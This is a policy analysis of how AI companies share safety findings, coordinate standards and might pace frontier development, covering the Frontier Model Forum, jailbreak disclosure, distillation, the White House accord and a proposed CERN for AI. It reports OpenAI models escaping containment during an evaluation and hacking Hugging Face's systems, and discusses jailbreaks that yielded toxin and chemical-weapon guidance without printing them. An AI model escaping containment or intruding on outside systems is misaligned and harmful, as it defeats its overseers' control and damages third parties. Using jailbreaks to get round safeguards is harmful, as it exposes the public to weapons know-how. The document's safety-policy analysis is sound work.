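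As of September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed further conditions for joining. An applicant had to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It had to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's deployment, and that it supported outside research, including third-party evaluations. It also had to commit to at least three years of financial support. The page listed no penalty for a member that stopped meeting these conditions.

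Members' fees pay for the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one representative from each of the six companies, all of which take part in the exchange. Most of the representatives are policy staff. In its launch text, *Our purpose*, the Forum promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but neither the annual report nor the mission page mentions one.

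The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside researchers with $12 million from the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors. Some of the funded work is too sensitive to publish in full. One grantee wrote roughly 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons and, at the end of 2025, was waiting for a review of whether the material could help an attacker before releasing it. The Forum has proposed tiered access to the results of biological safety tests in general, under which companies would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts, and keep the rest to themselves.

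### The March 2025 agreement

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and the legal protections it needed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
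- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members might share the identity of a possible attacker, a method of attack, or technical signs that an attack is under way.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. Examples are helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

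Capabilities of concern are probably the most awkward to share, because a company would be telling its rivals what its model can do, perhaps before release.

Recipients may use what they learn only for purposes connected with safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such uses. For instance, a company may test its own model against a jailbreak that another member found, or generate training data to close a known safety gap. It may not use the finding to develop its models' capabilities. This limit could be hard to apply, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model became good at finding software flaws can't forget it when she goes back to improving her own company's coding model.

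Unlike LIGO, the Forum describes no restriction on what its members may publish or study. Its rules apply to what a company does with other members' findings.

### How a finding reaches the other members

Suppose a tester at Anthropic finds a prompt that gets the company's model to explain how to make a toxin, and suspects that it would work on other companies' models. Anthropic decides whether to share the finding. If it does, the finding qualifies as a vulnerability and goes through a system the Forum built to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It should then reach the safeguards teams at the other companies, who can try the prompt on their own models and fix any weakness. The Forum may also use such findings to write guidance or build test sets for its members.

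The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement itself, and its public descriptions leave out several terms that would matter in a dispute. They don't give a deadline for sharing, or specify whether the sender can choose who receives a finding or whether a recipient must report that it has fixed the flaw. It is also unclear what happens to a company that leaks another's finding, or whether a company that leaves the Forum must stop using what it learned there.

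Around the time of the agreement, the Forum also took a simpler step, helping to notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. The announcement does not give the timing, so it is unclear whether these researchers received notice before the public did.

### What members have shared

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the exchange helped it develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said the exchange had led to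 "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

These statements are plausible but hard to assess. The Forum did not say how many findings were shared, in total or by each company, and gave no example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had reported it. It could have made much the same announcement whether six companies had each shared one old jailbreak or had exchanged serious findings every week.

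The February update also announced a plan to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this and did not name any companies. Sharing only among members leaves a gap because many jailbreaks work on models from several developers. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a manager at the research training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is not a member of the Forum, so it would not have received a warning through the members' exchange either.

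### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and all the parties both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law often requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, and the affected company usually leads it.

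A recent incident illustrates the difference. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of containment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes. Shutting the models out of those systems would be incident response. Formally notifying a government agency would be incident reporting. If OpenAI told Anthropic and Google how the models had escaped, so that those companies could check their own test environments, that would be information sharing.

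The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies would share less if telling another company about a flaw triggered a duty to tell a regulator. It also thinks that minor incidents and near misses should be reported voluntarily, because too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides of the same title (2026), which it presented at a NIST workshop two days later.

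There is a good argument for sharing findings in confidence, since engineers speak more freely when they aren't giving evidence against their employer. But the companies that would have to report to the government also fund the Forum, and they benefit if the duty to report is narrow. A private exchange cannot replace reporting, because the government learns only what a member chooses to tell it.

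### The exchange on distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about competitors, especially in China, that were copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to an existing "teacher" model and trains a new "student" model on the answers. This gives the student some of the teacher's abilities and costs much less than training a model from scratch. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and may allow customers to do it for some purposes. Distillation is "adversarial" when someone does it without authorisation.

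Most of the report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies wanted to detect copying, identify who was responsible and stop them. Sharing makes sense because a developer that spreads its questions across several companies' models may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. But the exchange was limited because the companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to tell each other.

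The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the reasonable safety argument that a copy of a model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. A company could spend months teaching its model to refuse questions about pathogens, and a student model trained on its answers about biology might not learn to refuse.

The commercial motive is at least as clear. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the whole effort as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. It is also unclear how much distillation contributes to those models. Transformer, which considers national security the real reason to act, acknowledged that outsiders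 did not know how much of the Chinese model Kimi K3's ability came from copying rather than its developers' own work.

The exchange probably serves both purposes, and the same evidence about suspicious accounts would be useful for either. The safety case is strong when someone extracts a model's knowledge of virology or hacking, but much weaker when someone copies its customer service style. The Forum's definition of a threat, unauthorised access to a model, does not distinguish between these cases. It is also unclear from the reports whether the 2025 agreement covers the exchange on distillation.

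Cooperation on distillation is also weak evidence that members share findings that make them look bad. All three companies lose customers to cheap copies, so each gains by helping the others stop the copying. A company that reports a dangerous flaw in its own model takes a risk mainly for other people's benefit, and may give its competitors something to use against it.

### Withholding a finding

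Because sharing is voluntary, a member that withholds a finding breaks no rule. The only likely breaches are leaking another member's disclosure and using it for a forbidden purpose, and the Forum's public documents list no penalty for either. Members might stop confiding in a company that never contributed. But a company could regularly share minor jailbreaks and withhold the serious ones, and the others would struggle to notice.

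Outsiders know even less than the members, though in principle they could look for indirect evidence. If a researcher reported a jailbreak to one member and it still worked on another member's model months later, either the first company had not passed it on or the second had not fixed it. But researchers who report flaws through the companies' reward programmes are often not free to make or publish this comparison.

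According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even fixed flaws without its consent. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. The second company may therefore learn of the jailbreak only if the first is willing to share it through the Forum.

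### How much confidentiality is necessary

Some secrecy is clearly justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before developers have fixed the flaw would give attackers instructions for misusing the model. The Forum adds that companies will stop sharing if they expect a regulator, a competitor or someone suing them to use the information against them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for a delay but object to indefinite silence. They prefer the practice in computer security, where the delay has traditionally been a few months. They also criticise companies for grading the severity of their own flaws, usually by private criteria, even though a high grade would damage their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and says even his organisation has no guarantee that a company will act on its findings. Both authors would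 benefit professionally if they could publish more, but their complaint about self-grading doesn't depend on that.

Anthropic already has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, may tell other affected companies, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on the company after the US government reportedly prompted a suspension of access to the model. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon would need stricter handling, because they remain dangerous even after the model is fixed.

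The two authors support the Forum's exchange and want members to use it more, but they ask for public information on how much members use it. For jailbreaks generally, they propose that an independent body publish the number researchers find, how serious they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. The Forum could publish similar totals without revealing any methods. These totals would show how often members used the exchange, though they could not expose a flaw that a company had told nobody about.

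In its May brief, the Forum promised more updates and lessons from the exchange "over the coming months". By September, the Forum's *Publications* listed newer briefs on AI agents and on testing models in several languages, but none on information sharing. Separately, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new standards body.

The most relevant change since then came in November 2026, when the Forum proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the scoring system that security specialists use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale considers how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had already published a draft scale in mid-2026 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also worked on. A shared scale would make it easier for members to tell each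 other which findings are urgent. It would help independent researchers less if each company still applied the scale to its own model and kept the evidence private.

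## Agreements between rival companies to set standards and slow development

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings, but they have not agreed to slow development. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that rivals coordinate on how fast they improve their models. That autumn, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body, and six companies signed an accord on safety controls at the White House.

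### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he had two main reasons for acting when he did. The first was that companies had begun to use AI systems to develop more capable ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, and safety research was not keeping up. The second was that OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July, when they attacked Hugging Face.

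Amodei first wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would work for an outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. They would have much the same access to a company's systems and training processes as its employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety procedures and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to let evaluators in, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own.

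In the next step, rival companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to development. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would need specified safety certifications before continuing. The companies could also restrict the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, Amodei wants an agreement that includes undemocratic governments, with international inspections to verify compliance.

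Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, much as MLPerf's submitters check one another's code. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

The September proposal included no obvious way to deal with a company that agreed to a limit and then ignored it. An embedded evaluator might discover the breach but could not stop the training run. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei addressed this by asking Congress for legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The law would let the government block training or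 a release, and would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), an otherwise hostile opinion piece, summarizes more of the second essay's proposals on disclosure. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. They would share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators, a form of tiered access. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

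### The planned Standards Authority

The idea of a joint standards body is older than Amodei's first essay. In July, Hassabis called for a mostly industry-funded American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Altman and Amodei had their own plans, and Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. Their companies were already discussing a joint body when Amodei called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work.

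Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. They continued without the government and tentatively named their planned organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

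According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It is unclear whether the public would see the incident reports. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

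The group had not settled who would belong, either. It did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a capability threshold that the authority would set. Stan notes that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In early December it still appeared to be a plan. An aggregator's claim that it had already launched is probably wrong, because the September reports say a working group was still listing possible leaders and had not contacted all of them, and there was no sign of a launch after that. Axios's review of the autumn's events at the end of November included the White House accord but not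 the authority, and found "no real enforcement" of anything.

### What FINRA has that a voluntary body lacks

The companies based their plan on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by the firms it oversees. It writes rules, inspects firms, and demands documents and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar an individual from working for any member firm.

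These penalties work because the federal Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and to join a registered association of brokers. For most firms, that association is FINRA. A broker therefore can't avoid the rules by declining to join, and it loses its business if FINRA expels it.

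The SEC also supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules. Firms and people whom FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court. A small broker that suspects its larger competitors of influencing a decision can therefore ask a public agency to overturn it.

An AI company could leave the Standards Authority and continue to train and sell models. It would lose its certificate and perhaps some reputation. The certificate could become valuable if insurers, large customers or government buyers demanded it, but they are not obliged to. It would also give the authority less influence than MLCommons has over advertised scores, because customers can tell that a language model is useful without a certificate.

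### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. An external auditor would evaluate both, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the results.

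The companies and the administration added dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls by 31 December 2026. Among other things, the controls are to ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls were to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

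Only the six signatories have made these promises, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking them. Each company chooses its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. The companies wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that breaks a public commitment. The FTC enforces a ban on deceiving consumers, which a company may violate by advertising safeguards it doesn't have. The deception would be fairly easy to show if a company announced an audit that never took place, but a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to test because nobody has defined "robust".

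The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility but fears that the government could use the accord's vagueness to punish companies with little justification. It also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A company that can't predict whether it would be protected has a reason to do the minimum and tell its auditor little.

In November, ten AI companies and six governments made similar promises in the Paris call for AI safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere agreed to permit some independent testing, warn early of danger and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

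State laws bind companies whether or not they have signed anything. Tam's *United States* lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. As of late November, several bills on audits and incident reports were before Congress but had not passed.

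### Why audits alone may not slow a race

The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) suggests that this omission matters a great deal. The paper considers three competing laboratories that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety always gets 5%, and each laboratory chooses a fixed share for capability research. The race begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each laboratory puts 50% into capability research, the race takes 18 months.

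Speed is dangerous in this model mainly because safety knowledge takes time to accumulate. A slower laboratory has more of that knowledge at each level of capability, although it also spends longer at each level. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory with a one-year lead over a rival is about 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

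Suppose one laboratory considers waiting another month. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe, and expresses the costs of waiting in comparable terms:

- Waiting costs the laboratory 0.25% because its income arrives later, and 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. The total is 2.75%.
- The other two laboratories don't wait. Its delay therefore removes only a third of the danger that a month's delay by all three would remove.
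- It will wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points.

If a common rule makes all three wait, nobody's chance of winning changes. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25 points, a threshold 33 times lower.

In general, the threshold for a racing laboratory is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly cost of waiting for income, κ measures how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so most of the pressure to hurry comes from the prize.

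| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| All three race, with 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| One slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule with no limit on delay, the same progress takes 69 months instead of 18.

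The row with 25% for safety is the closest to the accord. If audits persuaded every laboratory to spend five times as much on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall by about 21 percentage points. But the laboratories would also put more into capability research, because speed would be less dangerous and the prize just as attractive. Gan therefore expects the accord's audits to lower the risk without slowing the race. The model does not include how well the audits would work.

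The same logic applies to a company that slows down alone. When one laboratory drops to 0.06%, the others slow only to 35%, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if the rule bound everyone. Anthropic's six-week delay is a much smaller slowdown. It might still make Anthropic's own model safer, but these results give little reason to expect rivals to copy it.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose the 50% share. Gan therefore assumed the speed of the race and worked out what incentives could explain it. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the ratio between the two thresholds falls from 33 to about 7. If the probability at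 full speed is below roughly 12%, no strength of competition produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, although the questions were not specifically about a fast takeoff.

A research share of 0.06% is also close to a halt. It looks attractive in the model partly because the model leaves out the laboratories' income from customers during the race and the public's benefit from better AI. The argument about incentives is more convincing than the recommended speed, but it applies only to audits that leave the timetable to the company. An auditor who could make a company wait for a certificate, as under Amodei's checkpoints, would also limit its speed.

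In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. This contradicts the usual worry that openness speeds up dangerous work, but it depends on complete and instant publication. A laboratory that published after six months would keep a six-month lead, and one that kept some research private would still have a reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the publications and use them.

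### Antitrust law and the limits on penalties

Competitors may have trouble legally agreeing on a common rule about how fast to develop AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including price fixing and a bare promise among competitors to produce less, and companies can't defend these by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

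Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because the companies would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Companies that jointly pay for safety research but set their own timetables are in a stronger legal position than companies that simply agree to slow down.

The agreement may be illegal even if the companies have good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 case that the firm cites, engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that blamed competition for dangerous models would be making a similar argument, although the danger they describe is much greater.

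The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, anyone who successfully sues over the notified conduct can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. A standards organisation can qualify if its procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal.

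This protection is only partial, as Holland & Knight notes. An unreasonable agreement remains illegal, and the government can still sue. The Act's definition of a joint venture also excludes restrictions on research that members do outside the venture, unless they are reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of confidential information that members have contributed. If Google and OpenAI jointly tested models for dangerous abilities, the Act could cover the testing, but it probably would not cover a promise by each to slow its own separate research. For standards, the Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

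Antitrust risk also limits how a group could enforce its rules against a member that breaks them. Suppose four companies agree to cap the computing power used for a training run, and one exceeds the cap. The other three could not count on a court to enforce the contract, because courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law. A fine imposed by the group could be challenged on the same grounds. If the three jointly persuaded cloud providers to stop serving the fourth company, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

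The group would have safer options if the rule concerned safety rather than speed. It could withdraw a certificate after a fair procedure, or exclude the company that broke the rule from future joint research. An embedded evaluator could publish what happened. But the company would keep its new model and its lead, and Gan points out that a company that secretly speeds up still improves its odds when everyone else complies. An exclusivity clause has the same weakness if the group can't make the losses from a breach exceed the gains.

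Government involvement could remove much of this risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates, a plain agreement on prices, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. Amodei asked in September for government mediation or a narrow waiver of antitrust rules. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would avoid the problem if Congress imposed it, since companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. (Proposals for state-backed bans on separate development go further still.)

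### Whether incumbents would write the rules for themselves

Ferguson's suspicion is part of a wider objection that the leading companies would use safety rules to exclude rivals. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, but those costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

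Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which is consistent with that position.

The companies have a commercial motive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many of their safety concerns are genuine but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper models that anyone can download. Mozilla estimated in September that the best of these were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A company with such a short lead could gain a lot from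 a rule that delayed open models by a few months.

Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a good argument against exempting every small developer, but it does not address Sacks's objection about cost, because acting on it would bring more small companies under the rules.

The Standards Authority's planners intend to use a capability threshold, which addresses his concern better because a firm that adapts a modest model for hospitals would not have to pay for an assessment. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have a large say in where the threshold is set. They could set it just low enough to cover a competitor's next open model. A previously exempt developer would then have to meet standards it might have had no vote on.

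Outsiders would have more reason to trust the threshold if smaller companies and independent researchers helped set it and a public agency could overturn it on appeal. This would also make the authority more like FINRA, whose members can appeal to the SEC. But the three companies turned to self-regulation because the federal version had stalled, and as of early December no agency had agreed to hear appeals.

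## Proposals for a CERN for AI: openness in tiers

The planned Standards Authority would leave each company to train its own models. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" instead want governments to do advanced AI research together at a jointly funded institute, as European states share the cost of CERN's collider. They disagree about whether it should study only safety, be a European rival to the American companies, or replace the competing laboratories with a single project.

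Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the comparison to CERN in 2024 when she proposed a research council to pool Europe's AI resources. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, then outlined a possible design for such an institute.

### Mission, budget and legal form

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institute to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and develop applications that benefit society. The institute would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic questions, such as what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It would also train large models and design hardware. Programme Directors would run projects lasting five to seven years with unusual freedom, as at DARPA, the American defence research agency.

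The institute would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. *CERN for AI*, the centre's 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, gives a breakdown that adds up to €31.5 billion: €13 billion for 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 processors, €11.5 billion to connect and house them, €4.5 billion for staff, and €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs. The EU, member governments and companies would provide most of the money at the start. Later the institute could also earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power.

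Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up CERN for AI as a joint undertaking, a research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A joint undertaking can take public and private money, sell products, set its own salaries and admit some countries from outside the EU. It is also quick to create. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed, while a new treaty organisation like CERN would probably take years. But EuroHPC has struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff in 2023. It blamed its small administrative team and the scarcity of specialised experts, while the centre attributes EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance.

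The legal form also affects openness. CERN's duty to publish is in its treaty, which member states can't easily change. A joint undertaking would have only the duties that EU law gave it. Petropoulos and colleagues list seven requirements for the legal form, including flexible hiring and commercial applications, but a duty to publish isn't one of them.

### Who would govern it

Governments would control the institute, and companies would have only an advisory role:

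- The Member Representative Board would have one political representative from each country, and perhaps one from the European Commission to break ties. It would appoint the Executive Director and approve significant decisions about expanding programmes and releasing what they produce.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of independent experts, would advise on those decisions. It would also help write the institute's safety and security rules and check that staff follow them.
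- The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institute was keeping to its purpose, and would publish parts of its audits without interference from management.
- The Executive Director and four other directors would make the daily decisions. Each programme would also have a panel of outside experts.

Each state has one vote at CERN, but in a CERN for AI, votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A few large contributors might be able to block the release of a model, depending on the threshold, which the founding members would have to negotiate.

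### Membership and security levels

Full members would get a vote and access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and get access only to less sensitive research and to products that run on the institute's own computers. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Universities and companies from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. A company from a full member country could lose access if it had ties to an untrusted government.

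Research would also have two tiers, which Juijn and colleagues define with a five-level security scale from RAND, an American think tank. Most work would be in the lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, which should stop amateurs and opportunistic professional attackers. The upper tier would use level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers. Only level 5 is meant to withstand those hackers' top-priority operations, and the institute might need it later. The upper tier would have been demanding when the centre proposed it. No AI company had reached level 3 by September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

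The upper tier would hold some defensive work, such as automated cybersecurity, and models that exceeded set danger thresholds. It would also house a unit to assess AI risks and warn national authorities.

A member that broke the rules could lose its vote for a time, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership if it passed technology to outsiders or deliberately obstructed the institute. Petropoulos and colleagues don't specify who would investigate, whether the accused country could vote, or what an expelled country would have to give back. States sometimes impose such penalties. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

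The plan has no exclusivity clause. France could belong to the institute and still support Mistral, and a company that funded one of the institute's programmes could train a competing model.

### A harmless result and a dangerous one

Suppose researchers in Zurich and Toronto, working on one of the institute's programmes, find a way to detect when a small language model is making up an answer. Meanwhile, an internal team trains a model to protect hospital networks and discovers that it can also break into them without human help. The rules would treat the two results as follows:

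| Step | Method for detecting invented answers | Model that can break into networks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of security tier | The directors choose the lower tier after a three-month trial period | The directors choose the upper tier after a three-month trial period |
| Place of work | Partner institutions | The institute's secure premises |
| Approval of a paper | **Undefined**, but probably the Programme Director | **Undefined**, but possibly the Member Representative Board |
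| Release of the model | Open release by default; the person who approves it is **undefined** | The Scaling and Deployment Board proposes and the Member Representative Board approves |
| Recipients | Everyone | Full members, and perhaps selected companies or customers |
| Time limit for objections or secrecy | **Undefined** | **Undefined** |

The rules for models are clearer than the rules for papers. The institute would normally publish a model's weights. If that was too dangerous, it could license them to qualified companies, which would pay towards the research and build products. If even licensing was too risky, the institute would keep the weights and let customers use the model through its service. The hospital model would probably fall into the last group.

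A paper explaining how a team trained a model could be almost as useful to a hostile government as the model's weights. The Member Representative Board would approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions", but it isn't clear whether publishing a paper would count as one. Secrecy is supposed to be the exception, and a team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. But without an embargo period or a review date, a paper that the institute withheld for a good reason could stay secret after that reason no longer applied.

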